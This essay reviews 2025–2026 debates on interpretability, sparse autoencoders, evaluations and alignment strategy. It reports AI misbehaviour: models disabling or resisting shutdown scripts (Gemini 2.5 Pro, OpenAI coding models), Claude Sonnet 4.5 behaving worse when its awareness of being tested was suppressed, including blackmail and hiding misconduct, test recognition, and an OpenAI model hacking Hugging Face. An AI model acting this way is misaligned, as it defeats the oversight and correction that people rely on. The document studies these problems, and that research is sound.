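Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who blogs as agarriga, thinks that giving up on SAEs is "an overcorrection". He calls them the best attempt so far at separating the concepts inside a language model, and sees no other route to understanding such models fully. He wants more engineering, such as SAEs that use earlier tokens to decide which features should be active. He acknowledges that SAEs still explain only about 80% of the variance in the activations and that they did not help him in his own research. He also cites work in which SAEs, together with automatic descriptions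 of their features, seemed to do as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones. A random model has learned no concepts, so a readable feature description is poor evidence that an SAE has found one. Garriga-Alonso attributes much of this problem to the automatic descriptions, which he expects to improve. His case is strong only for someone who thinks a full understanding of these models is achievable and worth waiting for.

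The fullest defence of SAEs is by Peng and colleagues, who presented it at ICML 2026. They separate acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. SAEs have done badly at detection and steering, which begin with a concept the researcher has chosen. In other work, researchers are trying to find the concept. One project trained an SAE on news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers responded, and turned these into hypotheses about what attracts readers. In another, researchers at Anthropic studied a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit", which few people would have thought to train a probe for, was active before the model began the second line, so the model had apparently planned its rhyme.

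Faulty features also do less harm in discovery than in detection. After using an SAE to find a theme that may attract readers, a researcher can check the finding by labeling the headlines directly, without the SAE. A detector built on a feature has no such check, so every error in the feature becomes an error in the detector.

The division is less tidy than Peng and colleagues suggest. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to discover that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong, and that AI-written texts in another dataset tended to end in a full stop. Nobody had specified these problems beforehand, yet ordinary linear probes could also reveal them. In the other direction, an earlier study found SAEs better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which is a known concept. Peng and colleagues also proposed the division after most of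 these results were available, so it still needs testing on new ones.

Even if they are right, their argument hardly contradicts the DeepMind team, which had already listed exploration among the uses of SAEs. Many of the uses they propose are in medicine and the social sciences. These require people to apply SAEs to new questions, but perhaps few more people to design them.

### SAEs in late 2026

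Anthropic still uses SAEs on its most capable models. In February 2026, it listed SAE features among the "practical tools" it had tried while assessing the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. Its April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during training. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that document, Anthropic looked for SAE features linked to deception, distress and awareness of being tested.

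In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying behaviour that matters for safety, and described two practical problems: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features concern dull things such as syntax. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the model's activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE. In one example, where an assistant got a number puzzle wrong, the ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

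The fellows then had a Claude model judge the two kinds of SAE. It picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features and 95% of the time using the ordinary ones. But it preferred the averaged features as a description of the whole turn in 77% of cases. These early results only compare one SAE with another. They don't show whether either is more useful than having a language model read the transcript, the kind of simple baseline Smith and colleagues wanted researchers to try.

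Researchers outside the companies are still working on the faults the DeepMind team pointed to. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) is another attempt to choose better features for steering. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) warns that SAEs that behave alike may not have learned the same features. If two SAEs perform equally well but divide a model's activations into different concepts, at most one can have found the true concepts, and their performance does not show which.

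## Should interpretability researchers stop trying to reverse-engineer whole models?

During 2025 senior people also disagreed in public about the goal that SAEs were meant to serve. In April Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for many more people to work on interpretability. In May Dan Hendrycks, who runs a nonprofit called the Center for AI Safety, advised the field to cut back.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power. He thinks researchers will probably have one within five to ten years, but that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He therefore urges rival companies to spend more on interpretability, and academics, independent researchers and neuroscientists to take it up. As evidence, he cites recent progress at Anthropic, where researchers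 used SAEs to find over 30 million features in one model. They also traced a few chains of reasoning, such as the steps from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) listed interpretability methods that had looked promising and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that drove a model's decision, but they barely changed when researchers set layers of the model to random values. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubted that success was possible, because an advanced model takes up terabytes and any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly all of it, including the rare cases where much of the danger lies. They would rather study broad patterns across many neurons,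 as meteorologists study weather without tracking each molecule.

Model size is a weak objection to Amodei's plan, because a scan can detect most problems without summarising the whole model. It is a stronger objection to full reverse-engineering, because researchers who leave out the rare cases cannot rule out that deception is among them.

By July, Nanda had largely come to the same view of full reverse-engineering. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. According to the published summary of the interview, the field is probably too popular relative to other alignment research. In August, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field's success stories were multiplying fast, although many outsiders still dismissed it.

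### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its full case in December 2025. The team starts from the aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five, since AGI might arrive that soon. It also thinks models have recently become worth studying for safety. Some recognise tests or cheat on tasks, which earlier models hardly did, and researchers can now train a model to have a hidden goal and then check whether a method finds it.

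The conclusion still holds if some of the premises are weakened. The team would work in much the same way if AGI were 20 years off, because it thinks research goes faster when people find out early that they are wrong. Someone who expects AGI to be nothing like a language model has less reason to agree, but the team thinks such a person should also be less excited about nearly all experimental safety work.

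Its case against full reverse-engineering rests on obstacles that years of work had not removed. When researchers make an SAE larger, it picks up concepts the smaller one missed, so the reconstruction error contains real concepts as well as noise. When they disable one part of a model, other parts often make up for it, which hides what the disabled part was doing. Models also increasingly act over many steps, using tools and long written reasoning, and most existing techniques struggle with this.

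The team concluded that an additional interpretability researcher would probably do more good working on safety-relevant tasks with modern models. It still wanted reverse-engineering to continue as one of several approaches.

### How a goal and a test task fit together

Researchers can't yet experiment on the systems they worry about most, so the team recommends choosing a stepping-stone goal, which it calls a North Star, and pairing it with a "proxy task", a test that people can run today. For example, if the North Star is to discover hidden goals in powerful future systems, one group trains a model to have a secret goal, and a second group tries to find it without being told what it is. A test is good if success would make the researchers believe they had moved closer to the North Star. On a bad test, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly,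 even though it would miss every lie told without such a statement.

Researchers may also start from curiosity. In that case, the team suggests exploring for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a way to test what they found. The test can be as simple as predicting what a change to the prompt will do. It should not depend only on interpretability's own concepts, such as whether a feature looks meaningful on a chart.

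The team also wants people to try simple methods first. It had studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it worked through maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. It always complied once they told it to put shutdown first, so they didn't need to look inside the model. The explanation may not hold for every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

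### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its awareness of tests

The essay's main example is the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier, in which misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The details in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* make the result less dramatic.

Anthropic's researchers used 100 invented scenarios that offered the model a chance to do wrong, for instance by deleting files that would expose its misconduct. The model remarked that it was probably in a test more than 80% of the time, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then chose 14 directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Ten were SAE features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI under test and one describing an AI talking to a user. If a₁ and a₂ are the activations at the end of the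 two prompts, the direction and the steering are

v = a₁ − a₂

a′ = a − cv

where a is the model's activation at each token, a′ replaces it, and c sets the strength. Steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Only some of them produced misbehaviour, mostly at rates of 1% to 5%, and 8–9% was the highest. Ten random SAE features, applied at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced none, so the effect was not just damage to the model.

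The result also varied with the test:

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Highest misaligned rate, steered | Older model, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Eight bad responses to 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, and taking the highest of 14 results tends to overstate the effect. Still, the original score of 0% clearly made the model look better than it was. Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved in ways that did not depend on recognising them.

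The DeepMind team saw the case as more bad news for SAEs. The best method used a direction from a single pair of prompts, though a year earlier the team would have expected SAEs to help steer against an idea as abstract as being tested. In a talk, Nanda dismissed the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding as useless for this problem.

But Anthropic had not set up a fair comparison between the two kinds of direction. It adjusted the strengths by hand and scaled SAE features and prompt pairs differently. In a second experiment, an automated auditor ran 50 longer scenarios. Anthropic singled out two directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour, and one was an SAE feature labelled "fake or suspicious content". The researchers had found this feature and three others by looking for features that became more active on misalignment tests as training went on. This fits the DeepMind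 team's own view that SAEs are good at finding things nobody thought to look for.

It is also unclear why the steering worked. A direction meant to capture "this is a test" might also contain some of the model's reluctance to do harm, and weakening that reluctance would by itself produce misbehaviour. The DeepMind team and Anthropic both considered this and thought it unlikely here, partly because the prompt pairs did not mention good or bad conduct. Later work on other models makes the worry more serious. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that in the open model QwQ-32B, neurons involved in remarks about being tested overlap with directions for refusing requests, so suppressing one can weaken the other.

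Awareness of tests may not be a single thing either. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, looked at what another open model, Qwen3-32B, wrote before answering risky requests. It complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described the request as a test of its ability than when it described it as a test of its safety. Two interventions could therefore suppress the same amount of awareness and have opposite effects on behaviour. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing awareness did not raise the measured rate of self-preservation in either of the models steered this way.

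One success also doesn't show that looking inside a model is the best way to do this job. The DeepMind team could not think of another method it expected to beat steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a marker when it believes it is being evaluated. Adding a line to the model's instructions saying that the scenario was not an evaluation worked better than steering its activations. A more capable model might not believe such a line, but prompting is the first method on the DeepMind team's own list of methods to try.

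The underlying problem persists. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did and seems largely able to tell tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

### Are too many people reverse-engineering?

The advice to the marginal researcher seems to assume that too many people work on reverse-engineering. The team raised this objection itself and replied that this is "pretty hard to tell". It had the impression that most people in the field follow their curiosity instead of starting from a safety problem. But curiosity-driven work is much broader than reverse-engineering. The team doesn't count even SAEs as reverse-engineering, because their errors are too large and they describe what a model represents, not how it computes. By that definition, many of the researchers in the crowd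 that worried Smith and colleagues were never working on the agenda that the December essay asks people to leave.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* roughly estimates that 100 to 200 FTEs work on reverse-engineering and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability, which gives the team's position some support. At the midpoints of both ranges, the square-root rule from the earlier example implies that one more person adds about 1.8 times as much in pragmatic interpretability as in reverse-engineering, provided the two agendas matter equally. For anyone who values full understanding more than 1.8 times as much as pragmatic interpretability, the extra person adds more in reverse-engineering.

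Much of the essay doesn't depend on the premise that reverse-engineering is crowded. The advice to test one's findings would be just as good if only one person were reverse-engineering models. The claim that pragmatic work is neglected needs evidence of open problems in that area, and the team offers some. Few people had studied how models trained to reason step by step do so, and the team thought it was much easier to make a large difference there than with SAEs.

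The team's remaining argument is that interpretability probably has more basic science than it should, because many of its researchers enjoy it. Nobody has measured this, and people may also be better at work they enjoy. The team's members disagree about how much of the field should do basic science. So the essay gives a newcomer a decent reason to consider pragmatic projects first, but it gives someone making progress on reverse-engineering little reason to stop.

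### The case for full understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each print-out tells the programmer a little, but together they can still mislead. A proper debugger shows everything at once and often exposes wrong assumptions that the programmer had not noticed making. The difference matters most when two explanations fit the same outward behaviour, such as when a model that acts well could be either honest or scheming.

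Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working. Gao argues that many pragmatic methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their users are hoping they last long enough.

Gao also argues that ambitious work can be tested. To check an explanation of a feature, researchers can use the explanation alone to predict the feature's activity, replace the real values in the model with the predicted ones, and measure how much worse the model performs. To check a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly produces some behaviour, they can disable everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees plenty of room for progress in these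 scores, though they also show how far away the goal is.

Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels, and it left whole layers unexplained. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models with few connections to do this, which makes the comparison with 2022 less direct. Most neurons in these models are also much harder to interpret than the ones in the chosen circuits. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but Gao admits that full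 understanding may be impossible.

The two sides would judge this progress differently. The DeepMind team wants ambitious work to be tested on practical tasks, because it spent months reducing the error of its SAEs without learning how much a smaller error helped in practice. Gao's measures have a similar weakness. A circuit of six parts is easier to understand than one of 1,500, but its size doesn't show whether the method could expose a scheming model. Yet practical tasks on today's models can't easily show the benefit Gao cares about most, which is a warning before a method fails on a future model.

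A reader of Gao's essay objected that the goal was out of reach in principle. Answering even one question about a model with certainty means showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in it changes the answer, and that requires understanding the whole model. If Gao would settle for good but uncertain answers, the reader saw little reason to call the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. The same reader still wanted people to pursue most of the ambitious agendas. Another reader worried that when developers use a warning signal to correct a model, they reward it for hiding the signal. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause.

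### Do test tasks crowd out understanding?

Many opponents fear that if researchers have to show a better score, they will stop doing research that teaches them something but improves no score. Methods that look inside a model take more effort than prompting, and the team's rules make them compete with it, so a project that reveals how a model represents its own goals may lose out to a well-worded question. The team replies that a test can measure understanding, as in the exercise with the hidden goal. That answers part of the worry, but researchers still have to think of such a test fairly soon.

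The Sonnet 4.5 work departed from the method the essay mainly recommends. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic began by asking what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that the model blackmailed people more often. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not much help during the research. In another project he supervised, the researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction linked to the model's usual "assistant" character. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey's group can work this way because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models. If so, the essay's leading example is better evidence for working on the newest models than for choosing a test task early.

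David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability lab, defended curiosity with the example of Galileo. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recalls that Venetian glassmakers were already grinding lenses for spectacles when Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky, where there was nothing useful to see. A reader replied that Galileo had long been wrestling with the great questions of his time, and Bau agreed and changed the text. The corrected story is closer to the DeepMind team's advice, since Galileo had a question that the observations could help to settle. Still, it is hard to think of a practical task that would have justified looking at Jupiter. We also can't tell from one famous success how many curious people found nothing.

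A more technical objection draws on *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which argues that a good test score supports conclusions about other situations only if it rules out rival explanations of what is going on inside the model. In the Sonnet 4.5 result, for example, misbehaviour could have risen because the model was less aware of being tested or because it was less reluctant to do harm. Researchers can't tell which from the rate alone; they need to know more about what the directions represent. Even pragmatic work therefore needs some understanding of the model's insides, though far less than Gao is after.

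### New results in 2026

Researchers have made progress in reverse-engineering small models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied a model with few connections, the kind that Gao's team builds. They found that 12% to 31% of its weights each have a single short description of their purpose. That improves on explaining a few chosen circuits, though most of the weights still have no such description.

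The interpretability start-up Goodfire has been splitting models' weights, instead of their activations, into simpler parts. In May 2026 its researchers did this for a small language model, including the attention layers, which SAEs had handled poorly. The announcement, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calls the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. The DeepMind team had seen no sign that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough at the scale of the most capable systems. Goodfire's method avoids that cost because it works on existing models, but someone still has to show that it works on a large one.

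Pragmatic researchers had a success in the same month. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system trained to describe a model's activations in ordinary English. The paper reports that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model beat the baselines when they had this tool, sometimes without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned. This is the kind of evidence the DeepMind team had asked for, a complicated new method whose results on a safety task justify its complexity. But a language model writes the descriptions, and it may describe thoughts that the activations do not contain. An investigator can use the descriptions as leads to check, but Gao would want to know how the model arrived at the thought.

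## Why do some senior researchers object to evaluations and demonstrations?

Richard Ngo's long comment on Google DeepMind's December 2025 essay about pragmatic interpretability was mostly about other people's work. He thought that much of the field no longer tries to solve alignment. His examples included evaluations, alarming demonstrations of AI misbehaviour, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe enough to use. Among the people doing such work, he named Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR; Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios of how AI might develop; and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom he cited for "models of misalignment". That phrase probably refers to deliberately misaligned models like those described earlier.

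A test can show that a model will blackmail someone, but it doesn't change the model. The risk falls only if somebody acts on the result, such as a company delaying a release or a government passing a law. Ngo complained that most of the field was actually working on how to "write a really persuasive memo to send to politicians". (He had first written "almost the entire field", then softened it.) Even a perfect memo would not give politicians a method for aligning models.

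That is a fair description of a one-off demonstration, but engineers also use many evaluations to find out whether a change to a model's training worked. The 0% misalignment score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have misled Anthropic's own engineers as easily as it could have misled politicians. Deliberately misaligned models have technical uses too. Another commenter on the essay gave the example of writing the first few words of a model's answer, which can get today's models to reveal secrets but may fail on a smarter model that expects the trick. Researchers can check this now by teaching a model about the trick and trying again.

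Not everyone on Ngo's list thinks the problem is under control, either. Shortly before the exchange, Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current language models were pretty well aligned but that he still found the alignment of future ones very worrying.

Ngo also worried that newcomers might never learn that they could try to understand intelligence at a fundamental level. He thought that MIRI, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and a few others had once tried, and that those who had since given up at least knew what they were giving up. Like Bau, he preferred following curiosity to choosing projects by their expected impact. He cited Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would be used. A commenter replied that curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo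 answered that deep learning had put the attempt to understand cognition on hold in favour of better scores, though he admitted that such explanations are easy to construct afterwards.

### The exchange with Shah and Nanda

Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Ngo was treating a disputed assumption as obvious. Ngo had called the work on his list "marginalist", meaning it aims for small improvements. Shah replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that many people think such work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Nanda agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought many partial measures could add up to a large reduction in risk, whereas a search for a new paradigm might achieve even more or waste a lot of time.

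Shah then listed work that could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, AI control, and using AI to help people supervise other AI. Researchers might not know in advance that these methods would succeed, but Shah did not think they needed to.

Ngo responded by withdrawing the word "marginalist", which he said had mixed up two different complaints. He now distinguished three kinds of work:

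| Kind of work | How it would reduce risk | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Persuades governments or company leaders to act | Evaluations, demonstrations, forecasts, safety cases |
| Engineering | Makes models more aligned by finding what works | Monitoring written reasoning, AI control |
| Scientific | Explains something fundamental about intelligence | Agent foundations, ambitious interpretability |

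He wanted more of the scientific kind. He said one sign of it is that if it works, people will know before they have to rely on it. He thought most of Shah's examples could be done scientifically but mostly weren't. He considered pragmatic interpretability engineering in name and feared it would drift into politics. For example, a team that stops models from behaving differently when tested might use the method to fix them, or might end up using it mainly to produce better evidence for politicians.

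Shah accepted the clarification but pointed out that "engineering" in this sense covers much of what most people call science, including a lot of academic research. He and Ngo still disagreed. Ngo said that agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were about the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether evaluations, most governance work and the standard methods of training chatbots did good, did harm or made no difference overall. Shah thought that any of this work could backfire but that together it substantially reduced the expected risk. He put the chance that any given part of the field, including the scientific part, makes things worse at 10% or more.

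Shah also found it odd that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% and still expected so little from engineering. Shah's reasoning used a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle. If P is the chance that things go well and x measures everything that helps,

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and a small improvement Δx raises P by about P(1 − P)Δx

At P = 0.6, the gain is 0.24Δx. At P = 0.01, it is about 0.01Δx, roughly 1/24 as much. People should therefore expect modest improvements to matter a lot if they think the odds are roughly even, but not if they think doom is nearly certain.

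Shah saw a few views that would let Ngo answer his objection, but doubted that anyone really held them. One was that the world is already almost certain to go well or almost certain to go badly, and nobody knows which. Another was that people can barely tell which changes are improvements. Ngo did not choose between them in this exchange, but the second is close to the position he defended eight months later.

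Ngo admitted that saying everyone had "given up" was an exaggeration, and edited his comment to say that pragmatic interpretability was much more relevant to alignment than the work he was mainly criticizing. Shah accepted that he had misread Ngo as believing that everyone dies unless researchers understand intelligence deeply. They still disagreed about whether engineering work does more good than harm, and neither offered data.

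Kokotajlo objected for a different reason. He said that forecasting is not a small improvement to anything, and that his group's plans try to solve nearly all the problems at once. Ngo again regretted the word, but said that he counts political work as ambitious only if it tries to change the political system itself. By that standard, even a law that stopped dangerous training runs might not count as ambitious.

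### Did alignment research speed up AI?

In *What just happened?* (August 2026), subtitled "Pragmatism and Pessimization", Ngo argued that people working under the name of alignment had done much to advance AI capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He uses "pessimization" to mean producing the opposite of one's stated goal.

In November 2016, Christiano published an essay arguing that people might build AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He argued that nobody would know how to align such a system, so researchers should study that case straight away. Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, calls the essay a foundational text of an increasingly experimental field. Ngo thinks Christiano was right about how AI would develop but overlooked the possibility that a deeper understanding of intelligence could help align an AGI built without it. Ngo now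 hopes agent foundations will provide that understanding.

Around 2018, Christiano and others proposed several ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. They started with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a model, researchers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and they then train the original model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano and the others meant this to lead to more powerful methods of supervision. It led to chatbots, and Ngo says that, to a first approximation, the more powerful methods never came.

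At OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued that safety researchers needed stronger models to study, and led the work of scaling up GPT-3. Several researchers who cared about alignment worked on WebGPT, partly because they thought letting a model look things up online would make it more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI's safety team, helped start the company's first large language model and then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general language assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

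Researchers disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano has said that ordinary training on examples of good conversation would have had a very similar effect. Ngo counters with OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one over 100 times larger trained without it. But Barnes pointed out that the small model had been tuned to the tastes of the same people who judged it, and Ngo conceded that accounting for this could shrink the gap considerably.

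Many of these researchers justified speeding up AI by arguing that if they held back, unused computing power would pile up (an "overhang") and progress would later come in a sudden jump. Ngo replies that people used this argument for nearly every input to AI progress they wanted to work on, which left little that could slow progress later.

A commenter thought he had missed the point of the argument, which was about how long the world spends with nearly dangerous systems. The commenter said this period lasts longer if it begins before there is much hardware to run them on. Another commenter replied that the fastest progress now seemed likely to coincide with the fastest growth in hardware investment, which would make the plan very badly timed.

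Ngo does not claim to know whether speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks the question requires a kind of large-scale reasoning that he can't do reliably. He argues that people whose work tends to have the opposite of its intended effect should not have great power, and neither should a field that fails to notice this pattern. He therefore proposes giving up "alignment research" as a rallying cry. He still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, and says that most progress on it comes from people close to the alignment community. But he no longer wants to promote the field as a whole or defer to its consensus about what will help.

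This history is mostly about training methods, so it counts much more against the engineering work in Ngo's earlier division than against evaluations. It applies to evaluations only through the reasoning used to justify them. Someone who joins a company to test its models because somebody else would do it worse is guessing about what would happen otherwise, and Ngo no longer trusts that kind of guess.

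### What the critics of the essay said

Sam Marks, who by then led Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems on hard tasks, treated the argument as a possible reason to change careers. Marks would have made the same choices as Christiano, and agreed that anyone following a policy that had made things worse should stop. But Marks did not think Ngo had shown that these choices had made things worse. Today's models do far less damage than they are capable of. People can still read much of their reasoning, and the models are useful for tasks without a simple right answer, including some safety research. Marks thought past alignment work probably deserved some of the credit.

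Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but put most of this down to luck. In the same comments on *What just happened?*, a reader called Lukas argued that if the complaint is that the field did too much harm, the size of the harm and the benefit matters. Ngo replied that researchers can always defend their work by imagining a worse alternative. He wanted people to assume such defences were rationalisations unless the person making them had shown integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. Lukas thought this would rule out too much useful work.

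Lukas has the stronger argument on this point. Ngo's rule protects against self-deception, but it also makes his own claim hard to test, because it forbids defending past work by describing what would otherwise have happened. Ngo needs such comparisons himself, since claiming that alignment researchers sped up AI means claiming that it would have progressed more slowly without them.

Marks also disputed Ngo's idea of science, arguing that researchers who skip simple methods such as RLHF can't tell whether a more complicated method works for the reason they think. Marks thought that practical uses help to separate real findings from imagined ones, and that Ngo overrated anyone's ability to recognise progress by argument alone. Ngo said that he didn't want to forbid questions about capabilities. His call for science also went beyond theory, and he praised experiments that set out to explain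 something surprising, such as why some networks suddenly start to generalise long after they have memorised their training data.

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, doubted that many people were in a position to follow Ngo's advice. In early 2023, the group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including letting them write out their thinking. It published none of them and went back to theory. Researchers get no credit for work they don't publish, and for the next two years the group struggled to raise money and keep staff. Ngo replied that he was mainly addressing small groups that could learn to reward such restraint.

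Some of the comments changed Ngo's mind on details. He had criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale, but withdrew the criticism after readers gave evidence that OpenAI had delayed publication by about six months. He also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a long-standing critic of mainstream alignment work, had praised a follow-up to the first RLHF paper, particularly because its researchers had measured how the method breaks down when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards seeing RLHF as a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

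### Are there too many people in evaluations?

Ngo objects to the purpose of evaluations and does not argue that evaluators are running out of useful projects, so the staff counts given earlier are not evidence for or against his view. In the comment on his essay that came closest to a warning about crowding, a reader said that many junior people working on AI control had copied Redwood Research's experiments without understanding the reasons for them, partly because training programmes expect participants to start building something within days.

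Ngo's remarks on politics help explain his distrust of persuasion. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of strategies he considers likely to repeat past mistakes, which includes trying to convince the US government to take AGI much more seriously. He can easily imagine politicians passing a bill to "pause AI" that in practice hands the technology to one party, one favoured company or the military. Demonstrations carry a related risk, since showing how capable a model is may attract investors as well as frighten legislators.

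Other criticisms concern the quality of evaluations. A co-author of *Safetywashing* commented that about half of the safety benchmarks tested were highly correlated with general capabilities, so a better score on one of them may only mean that the model is smarter. This criticism doesn't apply to tests of dangerous abilities, which are supposed to track what a model can do. Google DeepMind's team called today's alignment evaluations "highly contrived", and noted that models can recognise text written by other models, which rules out most easy ways of producing realistic tests. That is a reason to want fewer evaluations of the current kind, but also more people who can build better ones.

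Some people who replied to Ngo do want more evaluators. Marks thinks people who want to improve the world would do much better at METR, the British and American government institutes that test AI, or a handful of similar organisations than by helping their favourite company build AI faster. Marks also considers better evidence about risk much more important than extra pressure on company leaders. Another commenter on *What just happened?* went further, saying most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably have a lot more impact at an outside or government evaluator.

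That commenter was answering the argument, close to Wei Dai's, that companies will fix obvious safety problems anyway. The commenter replied that a company may start work on a problem once it hurts the product, but the world would need far clearer evidence before it agreed to stop until the problem was solved. Evaluators can help supply that evidence, and they can also help after something has gone wrong. When an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood Research contributed partial outside analyses, according to the newsletter *AI 183 pre post mortem*. The incident also gives the objectors some support, because it got company leaders' attention without a staged demonstration.

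The case for more evaluators is strongest when the recruits would otherwise work on making models more capable. Neither Marks nor the other commenter compared evaluations with agent foundations, the choice Ngo wants newcomers to think about.

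## Does the field choose problems because they are easy?

In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth offers an explanation for why so few newcomers end up on the kind of work Ngo wants. He accuses most of the field of streetlighting and describes two ways researchers drift toward easy problems, one of which would operate even if everyone acted sensibly.

He takes it as given that they have drifted, and asks how it happened and what to do. Answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, he says, so he refers readers to a series of his earlier posts and to a 2022 essay by Nate Soares.

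### Who stays

Wentworth imagines two graduates joining a training programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. A few months later Alice understands why ELK is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results and carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see his results, though they can't easily tell whether his work makes human survival more likely.

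Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and that each year 20% of those on hard problems stay, compared with 80% of those on easy ones. After t years,

hard = 50 × 0.2ᵗ and easy = 50 × 0.8ᵗ

After two years, 2 people remain on hard problems and 32 on easy ones. Of those who remain, 94% work on easy problems, although the newcomers had no preference for them. The two groups would have ended up roughly equal only if 94 of the 100 newcomers had started on hard problems.

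A real field also gets new people every year. If 100 arrive annually and split the same way, the field settles at four people on easy problems for every one on hard problems. But among people with at least two years' experience, the ratio is 64 to 1. Most mentors come from this experienced group, so later newcomers would hear mainly about easy problems and would no longer split evenly.

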